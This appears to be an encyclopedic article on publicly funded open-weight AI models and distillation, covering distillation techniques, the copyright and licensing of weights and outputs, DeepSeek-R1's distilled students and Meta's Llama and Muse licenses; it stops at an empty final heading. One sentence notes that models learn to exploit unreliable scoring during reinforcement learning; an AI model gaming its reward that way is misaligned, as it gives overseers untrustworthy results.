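# Publicly Funded Open-Weight AI Models and the Right to Distill Them

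## Open weights, distillation and the right to distill

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers produced by training, and with a modest amount of code they are enough to run and modify the model. Several governments now fund open-weight models. Some officials, investors and researchers want governments to go further and use public money or bargaining power to make advanced models widely available, with legal permission to distill them. Distilling a model means training a second model, the student, on the outputs of the first, the teacher. Most companies that sell access to closed models forbid customers to build competing models this way.

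### Weights and levels of access

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It reads the text so far, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The weights are the billions of numbers used in that computation. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, point out that the software that runs the weights is usually simple to rewrite, so whoever has the weights has, for practical purposes, the model. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, estimates that training a leading model costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. She estimates that the resulting file is probably several terabytes, which is small enough to copy with a good internet connection and some disk space.

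Developers can share a model to different degrees. Under proprietary access, the owner keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program query another. Some owners also let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small dataset, without giving them the weights. In an open-weight release, the developer gives others the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 as examples. A fully open release also includes the training data, code and methods, so outsiders can study how the model was made and, with enough computing power, train it again.

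People often call all of these "open source", which causes confusion. Bengio and colleagues note that most releases described this way include neither the training code nor the data, and some have licenses that restrict use. They reserve "fully open" for models without such restrictions. The BigScience research collaboration published the weights, data and code of its multilingual model BLOOM but attached conditions on use, so BLOOM falls just short of "fully open". How much a developer publishes is a separate question from what the license lets people do with it.

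### Three ways to distill

*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces distillation to Buciluă and colleagues, who in 2006 trained a small model to mimic the predictions of a large group of models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the practice in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They defined a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs and argued that researchers had been wrong to identify it with the model's weights. A smaller network with quite different weights can learn the same mapping.

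Their method has the student match the teacher's probabilities, including the probabilities of wrong answers. A network that classifies pictures will give a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck and a far tinier chance of being a carrot. An ordinary training label (BMW, full stop) contains none of that. For a language model, take the unfinished sentence "The capital of Australia is", and suppose for simplicity that only three tokens can follow. The usual measure of the gap between teacher and student is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which *Online Knowledge Distillation with Diverse Peers* (2019) uses as its distillation loss:

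KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all the tokens.

| Next token | Teacher (p) | Student (q) | p ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.236 |
| Sydney | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.081 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.069 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.085 |

The loss is about 0.085 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). It would be zero if the two columns of probabilities agreed, and it can never be negative. Training computes the loss at each position in a text and adjusts the student's weights to reduce it. Here the adjustment raises Canberra and lowers the other two by equal amounts, because the student's probability for each of them is 0.1 too high.

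When a teacher is nearly certain, its small probabilities hardly affect the loss, so Hinton and colleagues flattened the teacher's probabilities during training. A network computes a raw score z, called a logit, for each option and converts the scores to probabilities with the formula exp(z/T) / Σ exp(z/T), where T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher T flattens the result, so at T = 2 the teacher's 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Teacher and student both use the higher temperature during training, and the student returns to 1 afterwards. Flattening also shrinks the training signal from the teacher by a factor of about T², so when the student also trains on ordinary labels, Hinton and colleagues multiply the loss on the teacher's probabilities by T² to compensate.

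They tried this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. Once they had corrected its learned bias against that answer, it recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It could only have learned about 3s from the small probabilities the large network gave to 3 when classifying other digits. These networks were tiny by current standards and did a narrow job, so the results demonstrate the mechanism but are little guide to how much of a modern language model's ability would transfer.

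Most distillation today is cruder. The developer sends the teacher a large number of prompts, stores the written answers, throws out the bad ones and fine-tunes the student to reproduce the rest. Toner describes this as a way of generating training data. If the teacher shows its intermediate reasoning, the developer can store that too. The developer needs only an account with a paid service, but each answer carries much less information than a set of probabilities. In the example above, the teacher would just write "Canberra", and the student would treat Sydney and Melbourne as equally wrong. It could recover the 0.2 and the 0.1 only by seeing the teacher answer the same question many times. Another weakness, identified in *SODA* (2026), is that a student copying finished answers gets no correction for its own errors.

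Using the teacher as a judge deals with that last problem. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, counts this as distillation too, alongside probability matching and training on written answers. It relies on reinforcement learning, which makes a model's better-scoring outputs more likely. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version for teachers that return only text. The student writes several answers to one prompt, and training scores them using feedback derived from the teacher, then adjusts the student's weights to favour the answers that scored well. The cycle repeats with new answers. Such feedback can give little detail. In an example from Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a student that answers 21 to an arithmetic problem learns that 21 is wrong, but not whether it took the operations in the wrong order or miscalculated.

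Real projects mix these methods, often over several generations of models. *The distillation panic*, an essay from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, describes a developer who uses a GPT model to make data for a small document-reading model, uses the small model to produce a much larger dataset, and trains a third model from scratch on that dataset. There is no agreed answer to whether the third model is a distillation of GPT, so anyone who drafts a permission or a ban has to decide. The same essay reports that Nvidia's Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and that the Olmo models from the nonprofit institute Ai2 were distilled from both open and closed models. Companies also distill their own models. According to Toner, Google's fast, cheap Gemini Flash models are distilled from larger Gemini models.

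### What the weights add

A paid query normally returns only text, but a developer who has the weights can see everything the model computes. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that the more refined distillation methods all use the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities, which closed services do not expose. With the weights, a developer can run the student's own attempt through the teacher and see, token by token, where the teacher would have chosen differently. This combines the strengths of probability matching and judging, because the student practises on its own answers and still gets detailed correction. In the sum that came out as 21, the teacher's probabilities could show which step the student got wrong.

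Some distillation methods use more than the teacher's output. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) describes students that copy the teacher's hidden states, which are the intermediate numbers between input and output, and its attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on the others. The paper calls these methods impractical for closed models like OpenAI's GPT-5. A developer can also run the teacher once on expensive hardware, record its probabilities and train many students from the recording, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls offline distillation. Somebody who has the weights can first fine-tune the teacher on, say, medical notes in Swahili and then distill the specialized model, without the risk that a provider closes their account partway through.

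Distilling from open weights has practical limits. Matching probabilities is simplest when teacher and student divide text into the same tokens, and researchers are still working on ways around that. Running a teacher of several terabytes also requires a rack of expensive machines, whereas a customer of a paid service rents a share of someone else's. A small laboratory that wants ten thousand good answers may well find it cheaper to buy them, if the terms allow it. Paid answers cannot provide the model itself, however, and Toner told the senators that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale and works only as one part of a longer training process.

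### Licenses, contracts and property

Suppose a customer of a closed service collects a million answers and posts them online, and a company that has never dealt with the provider trains a student model on them. Because the company never agreed to any terms, the provider can object only under copyright or trade secret law, and both may cover very little of what distillation takes from a model.

The provider's terms of service are a contract. American courts generally enforce such terms if the site displays them clearly enough, so the customer may be in breach. The company that found the answers online is not in breach because, as Henderson and Lemley point out, contracts don't bind everyone the way intellectual property rights do. Even the claim against the customer is uncertain. Federal copyright law overrides some state-law contract claims that amount to a private copyright, and courts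 disagree about which ones. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York held that Genius, a lyrics website, could not use its terms to stop Google from copying lyrics that Genius did not own. Henderson and Lemley think that court would view a ban on distillation in almost the same way. Several other appeals courts have been much more willing to enforce such contracts.

A license on downloadable weights ordinarily draws its force from copyright, even though it looks like a contract. Copying software without permission infringes copyright no matter who does it, so a developer can attach conditions to that permission and enforce them even against people who never agreed to them. But weights may have no author in the legal sense, because a training program sets their values and no person chooses them individually. They are also functional, and the US copyright statute excludes procedures and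 methods of operation. Courts do protect compiled software, which also looks like numbers to a human reader, but Henderson and Lemley answer that compiled software derives from code a person wrote. If they are right, a license on weights binds hardly anyone except the people who clicked to accept it, and copies often circulate with the terms altered or missing. When they wrote, no developer had tested the question by suing for damages or an injunction.

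The text a model writes has even less protection. According to the Congressional Research Service, American courts have so far not recognized copyright in any work that lacks a human author. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* argues more generally that copyright may not cover distillation, because copyright protects expression, whereas a distiller studies how a system behaves.

Commentators disagree about whether trade secret law covers distillation. The law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and it can apply even to someone with no relationship to the owner who obtains the information by improper means. Sokhansanj doubts that it fits, since any account holder can see ordinary outputs. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, replies that the secret lies in the behavior that emerges over millions of exchanges,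 behind paid and rate-limited accounts, and that a distiller can extract it only by systematic effort. Sokhansanj's objection seems stronger where a distiller buys a great many answers, because answers the provider sold openly do not obviously become a secret when collected in bulk. Fedasiuk's argument has more force where the distiller used fake accounts, though the claim then rests largely on the deception, which the US anti-hacking statute may cover directly. *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude* notes that Europe's Trade Secrets Directive leaves some room for reverse engineering a lawfully acquired product, unless a contract forbids it. Trade secret law does not help a developer who has published the weights, since publication ends the secrecy.

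A right to distill is legal permission to use a model as a teacher and to keep and share the student. It can come from a license on the weights, a contract for a service or a statute. If the law is as weak as Henderson and Lemley believe, many distillers need no permission. But a company with investors and cautious lawyers will not want to base a product on an untested theory, and a customer of a closed service has signed a contract that may restrict distillation even if copyright law does not. Express permission also settles what conditions apply to the student. On the Open Source Initiative's forum, contributors to *Distillation and OSS Licensing* debated whether a license could require students of an open model to be open too, and one of them saw no global consensus. OpenMDW, a permissive license for AI models, avoids the issue by putting no conditions on outputs.

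In its full form, the policy gives distillers both legal permission and access to the weights. With only a right to distill a closed model, they would be limited to its text output. If the weights were released with a ban on distillation, they could use any technique but would still face legal risk.

### The policy and the argument for it

A government can support an open-weight model by giving a grant, lending time on public computers, promising to buy services from the developer, or offering a company something else it wants in exchange for a release. Fedasiuk suggests several of these for the United States. One is to give developers a share of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which provides researchers with computing power, if they agree to license the resulting models permissively. A duty of that kind, attached to public support, is a funding condition. He also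 proposes that the Pentagon commit in advance to buying services for American open-weight models. He acknowledges that this would be expensive. The research resource alone was estimated to cost $2.6 billion over six years, before any addition for open weights.

The government must also decide whether to buy weights alone, a fully open model, or only permission to distill through a service whose weights stay private. Timing matters nearly as much. A release on launch day is worth most to users but costs a commercial developer most, while a release two years later may interest few people outside universities. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital lists several points still open to debate, including how far access should trail the most capable models of the day, who should qualify, what they should pay, and which capabilities should stay restricted. A conference presentation on the DePaul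 College of Law website outlines one compromise, in which the developer has exclusive control for a limited time and must then license the model. The license must specify whether users may train student models on the outputs, whether they may sell those models, and whether any conditions carry over to them.

The economic case for publicly funding open-weight models and letting people distill them rests on the fact that training a model costs far more than copying it. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and $100 to deliver to each additional user. If the developer charges $50,000, a university laboratory that would get $20,000 worth of use from the model goes without it. That wastes $19,900 of value, because one user's copy takes nothing from another's. Yet if every copy sold for $100, the developer would never recover its $100 million, and a developer who foresaw this would not train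 the model. Public funding avoids this problem, as it does for basic research, because taxpayers cover the training once and everyone gets copies at cost.

An open letter from Microsoft (2026) makes this argument in practical terms, saying that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. Microsoft has a commercial interest here, since it rents out the computers on which many of these organizations would run the models, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

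The argument has limits that its supporters sometimes overlook. It supports free weights but not free use, because copying a model costs almost nothing, while every answer it generates uses chips and electricity. Releasing the weights doesn't lower that running cost, but distilling the model into a smaller student does, which is a reason to include distillation in the policy. A developer could also shrink the loss without any public program by charging a laboratory less than a bank. The argument is strongest for a model that the public has paid for. A compulsory right to distill a model that a company trained at its own expense would give users the same benefit but weaken the incentive to train the next one.

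Opponents point out that nobody can recall a published model, even if it proves useful for cyberattacks or making weapons, and that users can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Defenders answer that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. Opponents also object that foreign rivals would receive the model on the same terms as the taxpayers who financed it, and that a free model from the state could undercut companies that would otherwise have invested in better ones. Officials might fund the wrong developer, or a model that private ones overtake before its release. Finally, if a license binds only the people who accept it, a government cannot rely on it to prevent forbidden uses of a published model.

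## DeepSeek-R1 and its permission to distill

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. DeepSeek published the weights under the MIT License, a permissive license common in software, and told users to "Distill & commercialize freely!" The service terms that DeepSeek (2025) issued the same day let API customers use outputs for "training other models (such as model distillation)". The API also gave customers the model's chain of thought, according to a translation of the press release in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*.

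DeepSeek's permission to distill R1 was a change of policy. A contributor to *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, pointed out that DeepSeek's V2 and V3 models carried the company's own license. That license, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, counted a student model as a derivative of its teacher even if the developer had trained it only on the teacher's output, so a student of V3 could inherit V3's conditions. R1's MIT License requires only that copies keep a copyright notice, which does not affect a student trained on R1's answers because it contains no copy of R1.

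Permission to distill through the API is less secure than permission attached to the weights. DeepSeek (2026) kept the clause permitting distillation when it revised its general terms in March 2026, but made it subject to the rest of the document, which forbids copying the service's content with robots. That ban might cover automated collection of training data. DeepSeek can also revise the terms at any time, whereas someone who downloaded R1 in January 2025 still has the weights and the license that came with them.

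### How DeepSeek made the students

DeepSeek distilled six smaller models itself and released them alongside R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes how. R1 starts from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-weight model, and gets most of its reasoning ability from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Partway through that training, the team had an intermediate version of R1 write several solutions to each of a large set of problems. They kept the correct solutions, except those that mixed languages or were hard to read. When a simple rule could not check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference solution. This produced about 600,000 samples, and roughly 200,000 more, covering writing, factual questions, translation and some software work, came from the data and methods behind V3.

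The final set held 804,745 samples, 49 percent of them mathematics and 26 percent code. The samples averaged 5,355 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion. Making the set took 5,000 hours of chip time, which Guo and colleagues price at $10,000. An outside laboratory could have bought the same amount of text from the API for about $9,400 at the launch price of $2.19 per million output tokens. It would have paid several times that to build the set, because it would also have paid for the answers it rejected.

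DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open-weight models on the samples, going through the whole set two or three times. Four were Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and two were Llama models from Meta, with 8 and 70 billion. DeepSeek had R1's weights and could have trained these students to match R1's output probabilities, but it used only written answers, a cruder method that any API customer could copy. The experiment is therefore good evidence of the value of permission to train on a teacher's text, but it doesn't measure the further value of having the teacher's weights.

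The scores below are percentages of problems solved, averaged over repeated attempts. AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students, and MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, and LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
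|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
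| Intermediate R1 | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| Finished R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

On AIME the gains from a larger student shrink quickly. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion weights adds 27 points, while going from 14 to 32 billion adds 3. The 32-billion student is within 1.4 points of the intermediate R1 that generated its reasoning samples, so it had little left to copy. On the science questions it is still 8.6 points behind. The comparison by size is rough, since the two smallest Qwen models were already specialized in mathematics and the 70-billion Llama had already been trained to follow instructions.

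A better comparison comes from one step in R1's own training, in which DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the same 800,000 samples. The resulting model scored 78.1 on AIME and 71.2 on GPQA Diamond. The 32-billion-parameter student trained on the same samples and scored 72.6 and 62.1, so most of the difference presumably comes from the larger base model's existing capabilities. The larger model also beat its teacher, the intermediate R1, on AIME. That is possible because the filter had removed the teacher's wrong answers, so the larger model trained only on correct ones. DeepSeek used only one set of samples, though, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a stronger teacher would have added.

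### Distillation against reinforcement learning alone

To test whether a small model could learn to reason without a teacher, Guo and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step, for more than 10,000 steps, which made over five million answers in all. It scored 47.0 percent on AIME 2024, against 72.6 for the distilled version. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap is about eight problems, but the distilled model also led by 17 points on LiveCodeBench and 7 on GPQA Diamond. Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the gap, because QwQ-32B-Preview, the Qwen team's own reasoning model of that size, scored a similar 50.0 on AIME.

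The training method suggests why a teacher helps so much. DeepSeek's version of reinforcement learning compares each answer with the others in its group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is an answer's reward and A is its advantage, which determines how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from that answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If one answer in 16 is correct, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation 0.242, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong one gets −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

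If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, only 1.6 percent of groups of 16 attempts will contain a correct answer. If copying a teacher first raises its success rate to one in ten, 81 percent will. AI researchers call this the cold-start problem. Guo and colleagues ran into something like it in early experiments with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which repeated themselves as their answers grew longer and barely improved on AIME. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics did better, scoring 22.3 percent after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

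The comparison between the two 32-billion-parameter models was not perfectly controlled. The distilled model also learned from 200,000 general samples, the other started without worked examples, and DeepSeek did not give the two runs equal computing power. Distillation and reinforcement learning can also be combined. DeepSeek left reinforcement learning out of the distilled models' training to isolate the effect of distillation, and Guo and colleagues expected that adding it would improve them substantially. The result is good evidence for starting with distillation where a teacher model exists, but it gives little support for skipping reinforcement learning afterward.

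### One large teacher or many small runs

The result suggests that a government would do better to pay for one strong teacher and let many laboratories distill it than to pay each laboratory to teach a small model reasoning from scratch. Distilling is cheap. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student took around 2 × 10²¹ operations. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, that is roughly 1,500 chip-hours, or $3,000 at the $2 an hour that Guo and colleagues assume.

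Most of the expense is in making the teacher. The same paper reports a cost of $294,000 for turning V3-Base into R1, including the experimental model that preceded it but excluding the training of V3-Base itself. Suppose a public teacher costs $50 million, within Toner's range for a leading model, and saves each laboratory $500,000. A hundred laboratories would have to use it before the savings covered the cost. Fewer would justify the cost if the students were also better than what the laboratories could have made alone, as DeepSeek's were.

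That sum does not account for the teacher models the laboratories can already use for free, which include R1, available since January 2025, and newer open-weight models. A government should therefore ask what its own model would add. It might be more capable, its developer might document the training data, or the state might guarantee future releases. It might also work better in the country's own language. DeepSeek trained R1 mostly on Chinese and English, and R1 sometimes reasoned in English when the question was in neither. A country whose officials work in Swahili or Finnish would get less from R1 than its mathematics scores suggest.

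The program would need small base models too. DeepSeek got its six from Alibaba and Meta, and its accounts don't include the cost of training them. Small training runs also cannot produce the next teacher model. Guo and colleagues conclude that progress beyond the existing frontier may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning, so a country that funded only student models would depend on whoever trained the teachers.

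This evidence comes from tests in mathematics, code and science, which suit the recipe unusually well because a program can check a sum or run a piece of code. That let DeepSeek train the teacher on millions of attempts and then remove its errors from the students' training data. No equivalent check exists for a legal brief or a letter to a patient. For tasks like these, DeepSeek relied on human-made examples and a short period of reinforcement learning, because models learn to exploit unreliable scoring. The paper gives no scores for the six students on writing, factual recall, following instructions or long software projects.

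Knowledge may transfer less readily than technique, judging by the scores the paper does report. The smallest student beat GPT-4o on AIME by almost 20 points, which Guo and colleagues call remarkable for a model of 1.5 billion weights. On GPQA Diamond it scored 33.8, compared with 49.9 for GPT-4o and about 25 for guessing. A ministry that wanted a small model to answer questions about benefits law would need knowledge more than technique, though it could give the model the relevant documents to read.

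Memorization may also have inflated the test scores. DeepSeek removed training texts that overlapped with test questions, but admits that its filter would miss paraphrases. R1 itself solved about 75 percent of the AIME 2025 problems, which did not exist when DeepSeek trained it, so it was evidently not just recalling answers. The paper does not report a similar test of the students.

### How licenses stack

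A student model gets its starting weights from a base model and its training examples from a teacher model, and each may come with a license. DeepSeek owned R1, so it needed nobody's permission to use R1's answers. But the Llama students began as copies of Meta's weights, and they were still modified versions of Llama after fine-tuning.

DeepSeek released the R1 series under the MIT License and allows distillation, according to its model card as reproduced in DeepInfra's *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B*. The card lists the students' Qwen base models as licensed under Apache 2.0, a permissive license that mainly requires anyone passing on the model to keep its notices and mark changes. The two Llama bases were under Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.3 licenses, which impose more conditions. A company that wants to avoid Meta's terms can choose the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, which scores about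 as well as the 70-billion-parameter Llama student on three of the four tests.

The labels people see first don't always reflect this. DeepSeek's own page for the larger Llama student, Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B*, is tagged "mit", while a compressed copy from another developer, Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B-unsloth-bnb-4bit*, is tagged "llama3.3". Searches filtered by license can therefore turn up the same student under two different sets of terms. Distributors can also add their own terms. For the smaller Llama student, NVIDIA's *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b* lists the MIT License, Meta's license, NVIDIA's own model license, and a separate agreement for the software package around the model.

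Even if Henderson and Lemley's doubts about licenses on weights are justified, a public agency will probably want to comply with every license involved. If it requires grantees to release student models under the MIT License, it must ensure that they start from a base model whose license permits this. A permissive license on the teacher model does not remove restrictions in the base model's license.

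A license also can't grant rights that belong to someone else. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3-Base's training data included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, but say they did not deliberately add such answers in the last phase of training. If OpenAI had an enforceable claim over that material, DeepSeek's MIT License would not remove it, though such a claim is hard to sustain because copyright in model outputs is weak.

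### Western students of Chinese teachers

Since R1, Western developers have used other Chinese models as teachers, sometimes at a much larger scale. In July 2026, the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights that it had trained from scratch. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the final phase of training used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot had released K2.5's weights a few months earlier, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives future research and practical applications as the reasons.

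According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's summary of the company's release materials, Thinking Machines pretrained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on synthetic data from open-weight teachers, including Kimi K2.5. It used most of the remaining computing power for reinforcement learning, collecting more than 30 million attempts. Its standing disclosures are vaguer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* says that the company generates and uses synthetic data, and Inkling's model card on Hugging Face mentions such data without naming Kimi, so a buyer tracing the model's origins could easily miss Kimi's role.

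Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* explains that Thinking Machines relied on Chinese models to solve the cold-start problem in training Inkling. Kimi's answers gave Inkling enough early successes for reinforcement learning to build on. The aim was not to make a cheaper copy, since Inkling is about as large as Kimi, which has roughly a trillion weights.

The finished model, Inkling, outscored its teacher, Kimi K2.5, on several tests. According to the model card on Hugging Face, Inkling scored 63.8 to Kimi's 51.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, and 54.3 percent to Kimi's 50.7 percent on SWE-bench Pro, which tests software repair. Inkling also scored much higher on FORTRESS, which tests how models handle dangerous requests, with 78.0 percent to Kimi's 54.1, so it did not simply inherit its teacher's weaknesses there. Kimi stayed ahead on a few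 tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, when the models could use tools.

The teacher's level evidently did not limit Inkling once reinforcement learning followed. Kimi's contribution is harder to determine because Thinking Machines has published no version of Inkling trained without it. The 2025 benchmark is also no longer useful, since every open-weight model on the card scored above 94 percent on the 2026 AIME. Scores differ more on SWE-bench Pro, where Moonshot's next model, Kimi K2.6, scored 58.6 percent and Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0. Inkling was still well short of the frontier, even with a good teacher and a great deal of reinforcement learning.

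Nvidia's Nemotron models are also Western students with Chinese teachers, and some companies build directly on Chinese models. In March 2026, the programmer Simon Willison noted reports that Composer 2, from the coding company Cursor, was built on Kimi K2.5. Kimi would then be its base rather than its teacher, so the license on Kimi's weights would matter for Composer 2 as Meta's license does for the students built on Llama.

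Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that Thinking Machines could lawfully train Inkling on Kimi's answers, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of GPT or Claude. Sequoia invests in AI companies that would gain from looser rules, but the difference in terms is real. It also alleges that some of the knowledge in Chinese models came from American ones without authorization. If so, American developers are learning from other American companies' models through Chinese ones, which Stratechery calls "distilling the distillation". Nobody has trained the same model with a closed American teacher for comparison, so it's unclear how much is lost by distilling indirectly. Inkling does show that permission can influence which teacher a developer picks, because by July 2026 Kimi K2.5 was far from the strongest model available.

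## Meta's Llama licenses and other terms on training with model outputs

Thinking Machines could train on Kimi's answers because Moonshot's license did not prohibit it. Until July 2024, Meta's licenses would have prohibited it from doing the same with Llama. Meta has revised its terms several times since 2023, each time changing how they distinguish between the model, its outputs and the models that others train on those outputs.

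### From a ban to a naming rule

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 for research only, according to SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide*. Llama 2 followed in July and allowed commercial use, but clause 1.b.v of Meta's *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* prohibited using the model or its outputs to "improve any other large language model (excluding Llama 2 or derivative works thereof)". A developer could train one version of Llama 2 on another's outputs, but not its own separate language model. Meta has since described this restriction as covering any AI model, "LLM or otherwise", although the clause mentions only large language models. Even on the narrower reading, the clause could stop a researcher from using Llama 2 to label the internal features of a smaller language model, if the labels then helped somebody improve that model.

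The license also restricted use by the largest technology companies. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before the release needed a separate license, which Meta could refuse at its discretion. For Llama 2 that month was June 2023, according to Fortune (2023), which treated the clause as a move to lock out rivals. The test counts users of everything a company and its affiliates offer, not just users of Llama. But it applies only at the release date, so a startup that passes 700 million users later keeps its rights to that version. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* kept the threshold.

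Meta kept the ban in the license for Llama 3, released in April 2024, and added a naming rule. Anyone who used the model "to create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve an AI model" and distributed the result had to begin its name with "Llama 3", according to the license text on Hugging Face. Meta dropped the ban three months later with Llama 3.1. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a marked-up comparison of the two licenses, shows that Meta deleted the clause and extended the naming rule to models trained on "any outputs or results" of Llama. Developers could now train any model on Llama's outputs and sell it, as long as its name began with "Llama". The Llama 3.1 release included a model with 405 billion weights, Meta's largest at the time, which the company promoted as a teacher for smaller models.

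Little else in the Llama 3.1 license seems to apply to a student model trained only on text generated by Llama. The acceptable use policy governs use of the "Llama Materials", which the license defines as the model, its code and its documentation, but not its outputs. The duties to display "Built with Llama" and to pass on a copy of the agreement apply to products that contain those materials, and a student trained on written answers contains none of Llama's weights. However, both duties also apply to "derivative works", which the license never defines, so Meta could argue that a student is one. DeepSeek's license for V3, by contrast, expressly counted students as derivatives.

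The naming rule also has problems. It applies only to models that a developer distributes, so a bank could train a student for internal use and give it any name. If a second teacher's license had the same kind of rule, a student of both couldn't comply, because each license would require a different word at the start of the name. Some developers also don't follow the rule closely. DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B from Llama's weights, but put "Llama" near the end of the name.

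Meta incorporates an acceptable use policy into each license. The policy prohibits weapons development, military use, fraud and the unlicensed practice of medicine or law, among other things. The Llama 4 policy, as reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, also withholds the license for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies based there. Meta released Llama 4 only in multimodal form, so a company in Helsinki had no right to run the model as a teacher, although it could use products that others had built on it. Researchers and government agencies can ask Meta for exceptions, which it considers case by case.

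### Meta's terms in 2026

In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, under the Apache 2.0 license, according to Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version of its Most Powerful AI*. Fortune (2026) thought Meta's commitment to open weights had become less clear over the preceding year. Meta distilled Glimmer from its closed model Muse Spark, according to its *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026), and anyone may now distill other models from Glimmer.

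Two months later Meta released a version of Muse Spark itself, with 816 billion weights, under a new Muse Model License. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions only "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, reports that products must display "Built with Muse", that users must accept a use policy, and that a company that takes in more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta to deploy the model. That is $240 million a year, so the limit affects many mid-sized companies, while the 700-million-user threshold affected only a handful of very large ones.

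In Lambert's reading, all of these conditions extend to outputs and derivatives, so it is legally unclear whether a developer can safely use the model to make training data. The license does allow internal research and internal applications. Lambert considers Muse Spark Open the strongest American open-weight model by a wide margin, so this uncertainty affects the most useful American teacher model that anyone can download. The Meta model that everyone can freely distill is much smaller. This arrangement makes commercial sense for Meta, because a rival could distill the large model and use the result to take customers from Meta's own services.

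### How other terms compare

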